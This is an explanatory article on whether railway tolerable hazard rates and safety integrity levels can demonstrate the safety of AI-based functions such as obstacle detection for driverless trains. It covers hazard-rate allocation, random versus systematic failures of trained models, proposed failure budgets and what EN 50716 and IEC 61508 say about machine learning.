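# Can tolerable hazard rates and safety integrity levels show that an AI-based railway system is safe?

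## What are tolerable hazard rates and safety integrity levels?

A tolerable hazard rate (THR) is the highest rate, per hour, at which a given railway hazard is allowed to occur. A hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest, that links a range of failure rates to how rigorously a system must be developed. Railway engineers use the two together to specify electronic equipment and to argue that it is safe enough for service. Typical examples are interlocking, which prevents conflicting routes from being set, and automatic train protection, which brakes a train that is about to exceed its permitted speed or go beyond the stretch of line it has permission to enter (its movement authority).

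The method comes from railway standards published by CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization. *EN 50126-2* (2017) sets out the steps from a hazard to an integrity level for any railway system. *EN 50129* (2026) adds requirements for signalling electronics, and a companion standard, EN 50716, covers software. For signalling, these standards are used instead of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronics. Railways outside Europe can use IEC 62278-2 (IEC, 2025), an international version of EN 50126-2 with much the same text.

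EN 50126-2 gives a procedure for setting THRs but no target values for particular railways. Someone therefore has to decide each THR for a specific system, and two railways can reach different figures for the same hazard.

### From a hazard to an integrity level

First, the railway duty holder defines the system, treats it as a black box and lists the hazards that appear at its boundary. The duty holder is the body accountable for running the railway, usually the train operator or the infrastructure manager. One of CENELEC's examples of a hazard is unintentional train motion, which can make a passenger fall in a station or contribute to a collision on the running line. A hazard may therefore lead to several accidents, and it may also have several causes.

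The hazard depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary. Suppose a driver brakes too late, the train takes too long to stop, and it passes a red signal into the path of another train. An analyst of the whole railway would treat the passed signal as the hazard, while an analyst of the train would treat the long braking distance as the hazard and the late braking as a cause inside the train. Protection equipment may still prevent a collision by triggering an emergency brake. For a camera system that looks for obstacles, the hazard at the boundary is a report of clear track when an obstacle is there.

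The duty holder then decides how much risk from each hazard is acceptable. EN 50126-2 permits three routes: following an established code of practice, comparing the system with an existing one, or estimating the risk explicitly. A numerical THR usually comes from explicit estimation. Risk here combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and railways often put severity on a single scale. *Missing the Mark?* (Gabler and Hiremath, 2024) describes the Australian scale, which counts one death as equal to ten serious injuries or 200 minor ones.

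The estimate works backwards from the accident to the hazard. In an invented example, a railway accepts one collision of a certain kind per 10⁹ hours, and one in fifty occurrences of the hazard ends in such a collision. The hazard may then occur fifty times as often as the collision, so the THR is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The result depends as much on the factor of fifty as on the accident target, and the factor is often less certain. Gabler and Hiremath observe that operators find it hard to assign a THR for a whole railway, but figures for a single subsystem such as an interlocking are fairly common.

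Responsibility then passes from the duty holder to the supplier, who analyses the system's internal failures, usually with a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the hazard at the top and works down through its possible causes. If any one of several failures can cause the hazard, the supplier adds their rates. If several must fail together, the combined rate is far lower, provided that the failures are independent. They are not independent in a common-cause failure, where several channels fail at once for the same reason, so EN 50126-2 includes a common-cause analysis among the supplier's tasks.

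The fault tree divides the THR among the system's functions, and each function's share is its tolerable functional unsafe failure rate (TFFR). CENELEC omits the word "unsafe" when it spells out the abbreviation, but *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) points out that the context makes clear that only unsafe failures count. The supplier then looks up the SIL for that TFFR in a table. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the train manufacturer Alstom, reproduces the table's four bands but labels them "tolerable hazard rate" where the standards have the TFFR. The right-hand column below converts each band into years of continuous operation for a single item.

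| Level | TFFR per hour | One unsafe failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |
| Basic Integrity | 10⁻⁵ or higher | about 11 years or less |

Basic Integrity covers safety-related functions with a TFFR of 10⁻⁵ per hour or higher, as well as functions that don't affect safety. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe SIL 4 as one failure in 100,000 years, which is true only near the strict end of the band. The figures also apply to a single item. A fleet of 1,000 devices running continuously, each with an unsafe failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, would average one unsafe failure about every 114 years.

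On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking and the control of the speed profile are SIL 4 functions, while the management of the vehicle doors is SIL 3. Automatic route setting, the software that requests routes from an interlocking, can have a lower SIL because the interlocking guards against unsafe requests. Gabler and Hiremath describe a SIL 2 design, with a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour on hardware failures that make it send unsafe requests repeatedly.

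After reading off the level, the supplier builds the function with the techniques prescribed for it and collects the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under EN 50126-2, the safety case contains a definition of the system, reports on quality management, safety management and the technical safety of the design, references to any related safety cases, and a conclusion. If the project requires it, an independent assessor reviews the safety case before acceptance. If the supplier discovers a new hazard, or cannot meet a requirement without a new operating rule, the duty holder has to revise the risk assessment.

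### A worked allocation

Gabler and Hiremath carry the arithmetic through for a signalling system. The hazard is that the system fails to detect the presence of a train, and its THR is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about one occurrence in 2,300 years. Eight interlocking or object controllers take part in the function, along with 60 axle counters, which establish whether a section of track is empty by counting the axles that enter and leave it. The power supply and the communication equipment count as one unit each, on the ground that the interlockings and axle counters fail safely and communicate over safety protocols. That makes 70 units, and an equal split gives each of them

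5 × 10⁻⁸ / 70 = 7.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

Together, the eight interlocking controllers receive 5.71 × 10⁻⁹ and the 60 axle counters receive 4.29 × 10⁻⁸. The power supply and the communications receive 7.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ each. The shares again add up to the THR, as they must when the failure of any one unit is enough to cause the hazard.

A single unit's share of the THR is below 10⁻⁹, the strictest value in the SIL table. This is consistent with the table because a SIL applies to a function rather than an item of equipment. The technical report *Railway applications*, which covered the allocation of safety integrity requirements until it was withdrawn in 2018, describes how the supplier apportions the THR to functions, determines the SIL of each function, and only then divides the rates further among items of equipment. The order matters because the 60 axle counters together fall in the SIL 3 band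 and the interlocking controllers together fall in the SIL 4 band, but a single axle counter's rate is below the table's range.

The equal split is also a convenience. A supplier whose axle counters fail less often than their share allows could let the power supply fail more often, as long as the total rate stays at or below 5 × 10⁻⁸. But the method does require that the more units can cause a hazard on their own, the less often each may fail.

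### Random and systematic failures

A random failure occurs at an unpredictable time but at a rate that engineers can estimate. The ISO definition reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* gives hardware degradation as the standard example. Engineers can't predict when a particular capacitor will break down, but across many thousands of capacitors, the proportion that fails each year is steady enough to use in calculations. A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or software, and it happens again whenever the same conditions recur. If a program contains an error in a rarely used branch, every copy of the program on the network will fail each time it reaches that branch.

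A SIL covers both random hardware failures and systematic faults. The supplier calculates a rate for random hardware failures and compares it with the TFFR. According to EN 50126, as quoted by Short, "only random failures are considered in the evaluation of the TFFR". For systematic faults, the supplier applies the development measures that the standards prescribe for the level instead of calculating a rate.

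The calculation starts from the failure rates of individual parts. Engineers take these from prediction handbooks, such as the US military's 217F, the Telcordia method and IEC 61709, or from parts-reliability databases such as NPRD and EPRD. Suppliers and infrastructure managers also record failures in service but rarely publish the records. If a function depends partly on a person, engineers can use comparable methods for human error, such as the Railway Action Reliability Assessment.

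Ordinary electronic parts fail far more often than once in 10⁹ hours. Signalling equipment can achieve such low rates only because most of its failures do not count towards the TFFR. Engineers design the equipment to fail in the safe direction. For example, an axle counter that breaks down should report its section as occupied, which stops the trains. The equipment also checks itself and forces a safe state when it detects a dangerous fault, which CENELEC calls negation. The TFFR covers only the few remaining failures, the dangerous ones that the equipment does not detect or does not negate in time.

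The measures against systematic faults include written requirements that engineers can trace through to tests, separate people for design, verification and validation, and rules for the code. EN 50128, the predecessor of EN 50716, required source code to be "readable, understandable and testable". Short notes that EN 50128 prescribed only two sets of software measures for the four levels, one for SIL 1 and SIL 2 and another for SIL 3 and SIL 4. The measures also do not help if the requirements are wrong, and the railway guidance of iESM warns that attention to systematic failures alone does not achieve a safe system.

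No analysis shows that software developed to SIL 4 will fail unsafely about once in 10⁸ to 10⁹ hours, though readers may easily infer this from the SIL table because it lists the calculated rates beside the prescribed measures. Short, a retired signalling engineer, recalls that the experts who wrote the standards at first relied on their own opinion to match measures to rates, because there was no service experience to test the match. He later tried to test it using manufacturers' and industry figures, from which he counted about 7.1 × 10⁸ operating hours for four types of interlocking and for on-board units of the European train control system. He knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of this equipment. Assuming one accident for the calculation, he obtained a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per equipment hour.

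This evidence is encouraging but has two weaknesses. First, most unsafe failures do not cause an accident, so they must happen more often than accidents. Short had first-hand accounts of three such failures, one during tests before commissioning. Second, treating zero accidents as one gives an upper limit with only about 63 per cent confidence. However, his count leaves out many systems for lack of data, and including them would lower the estimate if they too had no such accidents. It is fair to conclude that conventional SIL 4 signalling has a very good record, and that this record came after the standards.

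### Trained models, misses and false alarms

The steps for determining a SIL are the same whatever technology performs the function. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) argues that this holds for AI too, because the hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box. The difficulty is in showing that a system containing AI meets its SIL.

A trained model is a program whose behaviour results from fitting parameters to data. In conventional software a programmer writes down the rules. For a trained model the developers choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, supply examples, and let an algorithm adjust the numbers until the outputs match the examples well. The usual form is a neural network. Braband and Schäbe give the simplest case:

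F(x) = Σ νᵢ φ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The input x could be, for instance, the brightness of every pixel in a camera image. Each term of the sum multiplies the input values by a set of weights wᵢ, adds an offset bᵢ, passes the result through a fixed function φ, and scales it by a further weight νᵢ. Training means finding the weights and offsets that minimise a measure of how far the outputs are from the right answers on the training data. Networks for image recognition stack many such layers. The trained network contains no line of code that defines what a person on the track looks like, and it can be expected to work only on inputs that resemble its training data.

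An obstacle detector can miss an obstacle that is present (a false negative) or report one when the track is clear (a false alarm). For a given model, making one error rarer makes the other more common, as a simplified version of Braband and Schäbe's example shows. Suppose the model gives each image a score, and the train brakes when the score exceeds a threshold. Scores for clear track follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for obstacles follow one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. With the threshold at 2, the detector misses 2.3 per cent of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 2.3 per cent of clear images. Lowering the threshold to 1 cuts misses to 0.13 per cent but raises false alarms to 16 per cent. Reducing both requires a better model that pushes the two distributions further apart.

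A miss is the more dangerous error, and it can't be detected from the output, which is the same as when the line is empty. False alarms can also cause harm. Gabler and Hiremath point out that a train that stops for nothing may stop on a viaduct, in a tunnel, or on a gradient where a heavy freight train cannot start again.

These percentages are probabilities per image. A related figure is the probability per demand, where a demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act, such as an encounter with an obstacle. A THR, however, is a rate per hour, and EN 50126-2 lists mixing rates with probabilities as a common mistake in quantification. There is also disagreement over whether a model's errors count as random or systematic failures, and so whether the calculation or the prescribed measures should deal with them.

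### Why driverless trains need to see

Railways grade automation by what staff still have to do. At grade of automation 1 (GoA 1), a driver operates the train with automatic protection running in the background. At GoA 2, the train runs and stops by itself while a driver in the cab watches the line. At GoA 3, there is no driver but an attendant stays on board, and at GoA 4, the train runs with no staff on board.

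The Port Liner in Kobe has run without drivers (GoA 4) since 1981 and the Lille metro since 1983, long before image recognition was good enough to be useful. This was possible because their lines are closed. The trains run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, and there are no level crossings. In many driverless metros, screen doors or sensors guard the platform edge, the only place where large numbers of people come close to the track. Some trains have a bar at the front that triggers the brakes when it hits something, which limits the damage but does not prevent the impact. The safety argument is that obstacles rarely get onto the track, so there is no need to recognise them from a distance.

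That argument fails on an open line, where cars stop on level crossings, people and animals walk onto the track, and trees fall across it. Conventional signalling offers little help because it is designed to keep trains apart from each other. An axle counter, for example, detects wheels, so it cannot detect a fallen tree. The remaining protection is the driver's view of the line. A train braking at 1 m/s² from 160 km/h needs almost a kilometre to stop, which is often further than anyone can see an obstacle in a curve, at night or in fog. Drivers still stop for some obstacles and slow down for others, and they report what they have hit.

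An operator that wants GoA 4 on such a line can close the crossings and fence the route, which few main lines could afford, or it can use sensors and software to watch the track in place of the driver. Software that interprets camera images is almost always a trained model. Its designers have to state an operational design domain, the conditions of line, speed, weather and light in which it is meant to work, and the railway has to set a THR for missed detections as it would for any other hazard. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that railways so far use AI only in applications that are not safety-critical, and they name detecting an obstacle on the rails as a case in which the demands are too high for present use.

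## Are a trained model's errors random or systematic failures?

A trained model's errors have a systematic cause, but their timing resembles that of random failures. The model's parameters are fixed in training, so it gives the wrong output every time it is given certain images. The timing is unpredictable because it depends on what appears in front of the train.

The classification matters because, under EN 50126, only random failures count towards the TFFR. If misses are systematic, a supplier could show that the camera and the computer meet the TFFR even though the detector overlooks one person in a hundred. The prescribed development measures would then have to make misses negligible. If misses are random, they count towards the TFFR, and the supplier has to estimate how often they occur.

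### Fixed software and unpredictable inputs

Developers can freeze a model before delivery so that it no longer learns in service. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a frozen model is a mathematical function that always returns the same output for the same input. Its errors are therefore systematic.

Not all trained models are non-deterministic, although many writers describe them that way. Gabler and Hiremath list non-deterministic behaviour among the differences between AI and traditional software, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) calls machine-learning models in general non-deterministic. Some AI programs do vary from run to run. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, and a model that goes on learning changes its own parameters. Parallel processors may also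 add numbers in a different order each time and round them slightly differently. But an obstacle detector needs neither random choices nor learning in service, and rounding can affect its decision only when an image's score is almost exactly at the threshold.

People probably still call these errors random because the detectors look erratic. A detector may find a person in one video frame and miss the same person in the next. The two frames differ in thousands of pixels, however, and even a small difference can change the output. The network's output is hard to predict, but it is the same every time for the same image. Engineers can therefore replay a recorded miss and study it, and they gain nothing by running the same image through the network twice.

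Conventional software behaves similarly. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) describes it as a deterministic system that seems to fail at random because its inputs are random. One of the paper's examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults took effect only when the operator typed an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. The fault had been in the software from the start, but the failures looked random to anyone who did not know about it. Short adds that hardware failures are not random in any deeper sense, because they follow the laws of physics and an engineer who knew the exact state of a component could predict them.

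A frozen model therefore has a failure probability, even though nothing inside it is random. Pai writes it as

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. The term 1(x) equals 1 if the model's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is the probability that x is the next input. Software engineers call P(x) the operational profile. It depends on the line, the weather, the season and the people near the track, whereas 1(x) depends only on the model. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the same formula and equates the result with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508.

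It follows that the failure rate belongs to the model and its environment together. Suppose that a detector misses one obstacle in 10,000 in daylight and one in 100 on rainy nights, and that 10 per cent of its encounters with obstacles happen on rainy nights. Its overall miss probability is

0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 10⁻² = 1.09 × 10⁻³ per encounter.

If the share of rainy nights rises to 30 per cent in winter, the probability almost triples to 3.07 × 10⁻³, even though the software has not changed. Machine-learning researchers call such a change in the inputs distribution shift. This case is mild because the miss probability in each condition is known. If the line gets its first heavy snow and the training and test data contained none, nobody knows the miss probability in snow to include in the calculation.

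### What a failure rate assumes

Engineers who give a piece of equipment a failure rate make six assumptions:

- The rate is constant over time.
- Failures are unrelated to the input.
- Separate units fail independently.
- A specification defines what counts as a failure.
- The development process has made systematic faults negligible.
- The system and its environment stay as they were when the railway approved them.

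Schäbe and Braband show that software can satisfy the statistical part of this list. They aim to justify modelling software failures as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur at a constant average rate. The model requires that the chance of an event in a short interval is proportional to the interval's length, that two events practically never coincide, that the chance stays the same over time, and that events in one interval do not affect those in another. If a program contains many faults, each of which random inputs trigger rarely and independently, a limit theorem shows that its failures approximately follow a Poisson process. Independence and an unchanging environment, which Schäbe and Braband warn are the demanding conditions, are both difficult to achieve with a trained model.

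A frozen model does not wear out, which helps to keep its error rate constant. But the rate depends on conditions, and in the example above it is a hundred times higher on a rainy night than in daylight. A yearly average can still be correct for the railway as a whole, but it is a poor guide to the risk on a particular night. Pai accepts a constant miss probability only while the distribution of inputs is stable.

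The second assumption is false. A capacitor's failure doesn't depend on whether someone is on the track, but a network's miss depends on who or what is there, how far away it is and how it is lit. Misses in successive images are therefore correlated. Pai's example is a camera on a taxiing aircraft that has to recognise no-entry signs. The software examines 12 images and confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection. The network is allowed to miss the sign in one image out of ten. If the 12 results were independent, the probability of seven or more misses would be about 5 × 10⁻⁵, well below the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴. But the images show the same sign from nearly the same place, so a network that misses it once is likely to miss it again. If all 12 results were always the same, the probability would be 0.1, or 500 times the target. Pai concedes that the images are not independent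 and uses the calculation only to set requirements, which engineers must then verify on real image sequences. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) also assumes independent inputs, but for separate pictures, such as faces that users upload, where the assumption is much more plausible than for video.

Failures are also less independent across trains that use the same model than across hardware units of the same design. Axle counters contain separate components that degrade separately, whereas the trains all share the model's weaknesses. If the model handles fallen branches under snow badly, every train on the line is at risk on the same morning. The average failure rate for the fleet may be right, but the failures will come in clusters. The same problem affects several detectors on one train.

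Defining a failure is simple for an axle counter, which fails unsafely if it reports an occupied section as clear. For an obstacle detector, someone must decide whether a fox, an empty cardboard box or a person standing a metre from the rail counts as an obstacle, and at what distance the detector must report it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) requires any reliability assessment to state both the intended use and what counts as a failure. Engineers can meet this requirement for obstacle detection by specifying, for example, a minimum size and a zone around the track. They then compare the detector's output with human-made image labels, and a wrong label can hide an obstacle that the detector missed.

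Trained models most clearly violate the fifth assumption, that systematic failures are negligible compared with random ones. Schäbe and Braband describe this as the normal presumption for equipment developed to a functional safety standard. A trained model's misses are not negligible. Pai's network meets its requirement while missing one image in ten, and no known training method guarantees a network without errors.

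The last assumption is that neither the system nor its environment changes after approval. The software in Ariane 4's guidance system flew on 116 launches, and Schäbe and Braband assume for their argument that it worked without error on all of them. Ariane 5 reused the same software. On its first flight in 1996, the new rocket's greater horizontal acceleration produced a value that the software could not convert, and both the main and the back-up computers crashed. A different camera, a new type of level crossing or a transfer to another line could have a similar effect on an obstacle detector. Retraining changes the function itself. Schäbe and Braband say that even a corrected program is normally a different component, so operating hours from before the correction no longer count.

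### A failure budget for the algorithm

The same two engineers, Braband and Schäbe, later proposed a way to include trained models in the calculation. They observe that learning is statistical fitting, much like drawing a straight line through points on a graph. A line fitted to a limited sample will be somewhat wrong, and a statistician can often calculate by how much. They argue that if a safety function depends on such a fit, part of its budget for dangerous random failures should go to the algorithm.

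They use four small data sets, published by the statistician Francis Anscombe in 1973, to show what can go wrong. The usual statistical measures and the fitted line agree to at least two decimal places for all four sets, yet the graphs look very different. In one set, the points scatter around a line as they should. Another follows a curve, so a line is the wrong model. A third contains an outlier that tilts the line, and in the fourth a single remote point determines the slope. A developer who looked only at the summary figures would accept all four fits.

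Braband and Schäbe derive their conditions from these cases. First, the form of the model must suit the problem. For neural networks, they rely on a theorem that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough terms. They therefore suggest using a single large layer. The developer would still have to justify assuming that a continuous function separates the classes, since whether one does depends on the application. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

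The training data must be representative, so the system has to operate in an environment similar to the one where the data were collected. The railway might need operating rules to ensure this. Developers must also be able to detect outliers, which can be difficult. A misclassified training example may be an isolated case, or it may belong to a region of similar cases that the model gets wrong. Braband and Schäbe consider this problem resolved if the model classifies all the training data correctly, or if the developer can calculate the error probability well, giving more weight to the more important errors. Correct classification of the training data is weak evidence on its own, because a large network can memorise the data and still fail on new images.

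Their worked example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured value. The value follows a normal distribution in each group, and the developers estimate the mean and standard deviation from samples. They use pessimistic limits for both to calculate α, the probability of a dangerous misclassification. For each limit, γ is the probability that the true value lies beyond it. The algorithm's total failure probability is then at most α + 2γ, because the sum counts every case with a wrong limit as a failure.

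IEC 61508 allows a SIL 1 function to fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm:

0.1 = 0.05 (hardware) + 0.05 (algorithm)

0.05 = α + 2γ = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125

The developers therefore need 98.75 per cent confidence in each limit. For SIL 4, Braband and Schäbe state the threshold of 10⁻⁴ per demand and leave the calculation to the reader. With the same proportions it is

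10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ (hardware) + 5 × 10⁻⁵ (algorithm)

5 × 10⁻⁵ = α + 2γ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ + 2 × 1.25 × 10⁻⁵

The confidence in each limit must now be 99.99875 per cent, and the system may make a dangerous misclassification at most once in 40,000 demands.

The simplified obstacle detector from the previous section (mean scores of 0 for clear track and 4 for obstacles, standard deviation 1) shows how much harder this is. Suppose that the developers estimate the obstacle scores from 100 examples and that each image counts as one demand. To meet the SIL 1 figures, they have to set the braking threshold about 2.6 standard deviations below the obstacle mean, and the train brakes on 7 per cent of clear images. For SIL 4 the distance is about 6.1 standard deviations, and the train brakes on 98 per cent of clear images. With 10,000 examples the distance falls to 4.2, but the train still brakes on more than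 half of clear images. More examples make the estimates more precise, but only a better model can move the scores for clear track and obstacles further apart.

Even these results depend on assuming a normal distribution. At SIL 4 the calculation concerns the most extreme 1 in 40,000 obstacles, and a sample of 10,000 will usually contain none of them. The developers then have no data to check whether the distribution has the assumed shape at that extreme. Braband and Schäbe make a related point when they call their example academic because it takes the true model as known.

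They also refer to "random behavior of the software itself", which is misleading because the classifier in their example is a fixed threshold. The randomness comes from the objects it sorts and from the sample used to set the threshold. Their budget argument works equally well if the software is deterministic and the inputs vary.

Braband and Schäbe end with a research challenge. A developer is given a set of points on a plane, each belonging to one of two classes, and has to build a classifier for a safety-related decision at a given SIL. The developer does not know what process generated the points but has some control over how many there are, and may use any classification method. The challenge is to state the assumptions under which the developer could make a safety argument according to a recognised standard, and to explain how to check those assumptions in practice. Braband and Schäbe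 conclude that if no one can do this for points on a plane, at least some classes of AI algorithm cannot be used for safety-related functions. Pai's later method does not meet the challenge, because it derives requirements for a network but leaves open how to verify them.

### The case for process and argument

Khlaaf rejects random-failure techniques for AI, arguing that software failures are systematic and can be removed only by changing the design or the documentation. In Khlaaf's view, measuring software safety through random failures is "technically infeasible" and distracts engineers from the design problems that cause the failures. Khlaaf recommends analysing hazards across the whole system, within a stated operational design domain.

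The second part of the objection is sound. An engineer who knows only that the miss rate is one in 1,000 cannot tell that the detector misses most people in wheelchairs, and so does not know what to correct. The claim of infeasibility is too strong, since a frozen model in a stated environment has a well-defined failure probability. That probability may be very hard to estimate, but this is a different objection. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) combines the two positions for driverless freight trains. It calls misclassifications systematic errors, but also estimates a residual probability for them and includes them in a fault tree. For the rest of the software, it relies on SIL 4 development and assumes that no systematic faults remain.

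The disagreement is older than machine learning. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) disputes the claim that software fails randomly and that engineers can predict its failures with the statistics they use for hardware. It notes that IEC 61508 accepts such techniques, but DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, rejects them.

According to Bishop's *SILs and Software* (2005), Britain's Health and Safety Executive introduced safety integrity levels to avoid putting a number on software failure, because people thought they could not treat systematic failures as probabilities. IEC 61508 later attached failure rates and lists of recommended techniques to the levels. Bishop found "no technical basis" for the implied link between the techniques and the failure rates. Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, complains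 that standards derive the levels in different ways and that none explains the concept satisfactorily.

Bishop supported the criticism with a formula and a real project. If a program contains N faults, and its developers test it for T hours under realistic conditions and correct each fault the first time it causes a failure, the failure rate afterwards is at most

λ = N / (e · T), where e ≈ 2.718.

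After 10,000 hours of testing, the upper limit of SIL 1, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, allows an average of only 0.27 dangerous faults per program. The upper limit of SIL 4 allows about 0.0003, so the developers would have to be almost certain that the program contained no dangerous fault.

The project developed a safety-related system of 200,000 lines, using a process that complied with SIL 1. The developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained at release. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the formula guaranteed a mean time between dangerous failures of only 1,440 to 2,880 hours, whereas SIL 1 requires at least 100,000. The system then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which suggests that the formula is cautious, but 3,000 hours is far too short to show SIL 1. Bishop added that larger programs tend to have more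 faults, so the same techniques cannot give the same failure rate for 1,000 lines and for a million.

These criticisms weaken the common claim that a SIL establishes the failure rate of conventional software, while trained models have no such assurance. Conventional signalling does have a service record, which Short counted, but trained obstacle detectors have no comparable record. Bishop's formula also helps little with these detectors, because it requires distinct faults that developers can count and correct one at a time. An error in a network results from many weights together, and retraining to remove one miss may introduce others.

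### Recent replies

Most work from 2025 and 2026 gives trained models a failure probability tied to stated conditions of use. Pai takes this approach, although aviation practice leaves software errors out of fault trees and controls them through development rigour. Pai argues that a neural network's insufficient performance can be included in a fault tree because the distribution of inputs gives it a probability. Pai does not propose abandoning development rigour, and expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a numerical target for such components.

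Research on large language models, the kind behind chatbots, takes a similar position. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a standard definition of software reliability, the probability of failure-free operation for a specified time in a specified environment. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* concludes that the same model can be more reliable for one user than for another. For a railway, this means that evidence from a fenced suburban line does not automatically apply to a rural line with level crossings.

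Another proposal is to deal with distribution shift while the system is running. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) compares a traffic-sign recognition system with and without SafeML, a component that indicates whether to trust the recognition. Without SafeML, the system's response depended only on the recognised sign and on circumstances such as speed. SafeML also let the system switch to its most cautious state when the recognition was unreliable, though in one case it did so on a false alarm. The comparison covers a small set of chosen scenarios, so it gives no failure rate for SafeML. A railway that relied on such a monitor would have to estimate how often the monitor fails to detect a shift, and that rate would also depend on the environment.

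## What do railway and functional-safety standards say about machine learning?

None of the main railway or functional-safety standards prohibits trained models in safety functions. EN 50716, the current railway software standard, advises against them at every safety integrity level, and a supplier who uses one anyway has to justify the choice in writing. Newer documents explain how to develop and monitor AI for safety functions, but they set no maximum error rate. The EU's AI Act affects trains mainly through existing railway law.

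### AI for fault correction

IEC 61508 grades software techniques for each SIL. One of its tables grades "artificial intelligence / fault correction" as "not recommended" for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe argue that this entry covers AI that repairs a control system, not AI that performs the safety function itself. They base this on part 7 of the standard, which describes AI as an aid to forecasting faults, correcting them and planning maintenance.

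The next entry in the table, dynamic reconfiguration, has the same grade and supports their reading. Suppose a processor in an interlocking fails and a program decides on the spot how to divide its tasks among the others. Nobody could have tested the resulting arrangement in advance, so the interlocking would no longer be predictable. An obstacle detector performs the same task all the time and doesn't rearrange anything when a component fails, and its developers can test it before delivery.

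Braband and Schäbe are probably right about what the entry means, because Part 7 assumes that engineers can derive the AI's rules from the specification and check them against it. That fits older expert systems with hand-written rules but not neural networks. However, their reading shows only that this entry does not advise against trained models. IEC 61508 still requires the system to be predictable, a requirement Braband and Schäbe accept. They propose counting a trained model as predictable if its error probability is known, but this is their own extension of the standard.

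Zeller and Schnitzer note in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (2025) that neither IEC 61508 nor EN 50126 yet covers the development of machine-learning models. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues (2026) still cite the 2010 edition of IEC 61508.

EN 50128 contained a similar passage on forecasting and correcting faults. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) report that the standard accepted AI for these tasks only at SIL 0, the level below SIL 1. Later standards replaced SIL 0 with Basic Integrity.

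### The entry in EN 50716

EN 50716, *Railway Applications – Requirements for software development*, appeared in November 2023. It replaces both EN 50128 and EN 50657, the standard for software on board trains. National standards bodies have until 30 October 2026 to withdraw any conflicting standards.

Table A.3 of EN 50716, which lists techniques for software architecture, has an entry called "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". Gabler and Hiremath report that the entry is graded "not recommended" from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For Basic Integrity, the table makes no recommendation for or against. The entry doesn't mention fault correction, and it refers to an annex about machine-learning applications that have to meet a SIL. Braband and Schäbe's reading of IEC 61508 therefore doesn't apply to EN 50716, whose entry covers a trained obstacle detector.

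"Not recommended" is the lowest grade in EN 50716, which has no grade that prohibits a technique. A supplier who uses a technique with this grade must explain why in the software quality assurance plan or a document that the plan refers to. The supplier also cannot be as sure that the assessor will accept the choice. For many tasks, EN 50716 lists approved combinations of techniques. If a supplier uses one of them, the assessor has to accept it and checks only whether the supplier applied it correctly. If the supplier justifies a different set, the assessor "may find this acceptable".

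One approved combination of techniques for the architecture of SIL 3 and SIL 4 software is defensive programming, diverse programming, fully defined interfaces, a structured methodology and one further technique, such as error-detecting codes. Defensive programming checks for implausible values while the program runs, and diverse programming uses different versions of a program to perform the same task. A supplier that applied all of these techniques to the software around a neural network would still have to persuade the assessor that the network itself is acceptable.

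Annex C explains the committee's reasons but, as guidance, adds no requirements. It divides machine learning into collecting the training data, building a model whose parameters are not yet set, and writing the algorithm that sets them. The model and the algorithm are ordinary software, so if the function has a SIL, the supplier has to develop both according to EN 50716. The same probably applies to the software of the computer that runs the trained model.

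For the trained model, the annex lists four problems that the committee was not confident anyone could solve with existing techniques or those under development:

- The training data must include enough cases to make it sufficiently unlikely that the model will meet an unrepresented situation in service.
- Engineers cannot analyse the structure of the trained software, so they do not know how much of it their tests have covered.
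- The model approximates the intended function statistically, and someone has to check that it has learned the right one.
- A small change to an image can completely change the result, partly because the model has learned correlations and not causes.

The annex does not define "sufficiently unlikely" or connect it with a TFFR. EN 50716 classifies every software fault as systematic, so a supplier who follows it cannot treat a detector's misses as random software failures. The standard therefore has no equivalent of Braband and Schäbe's failure budget for the algorithm.

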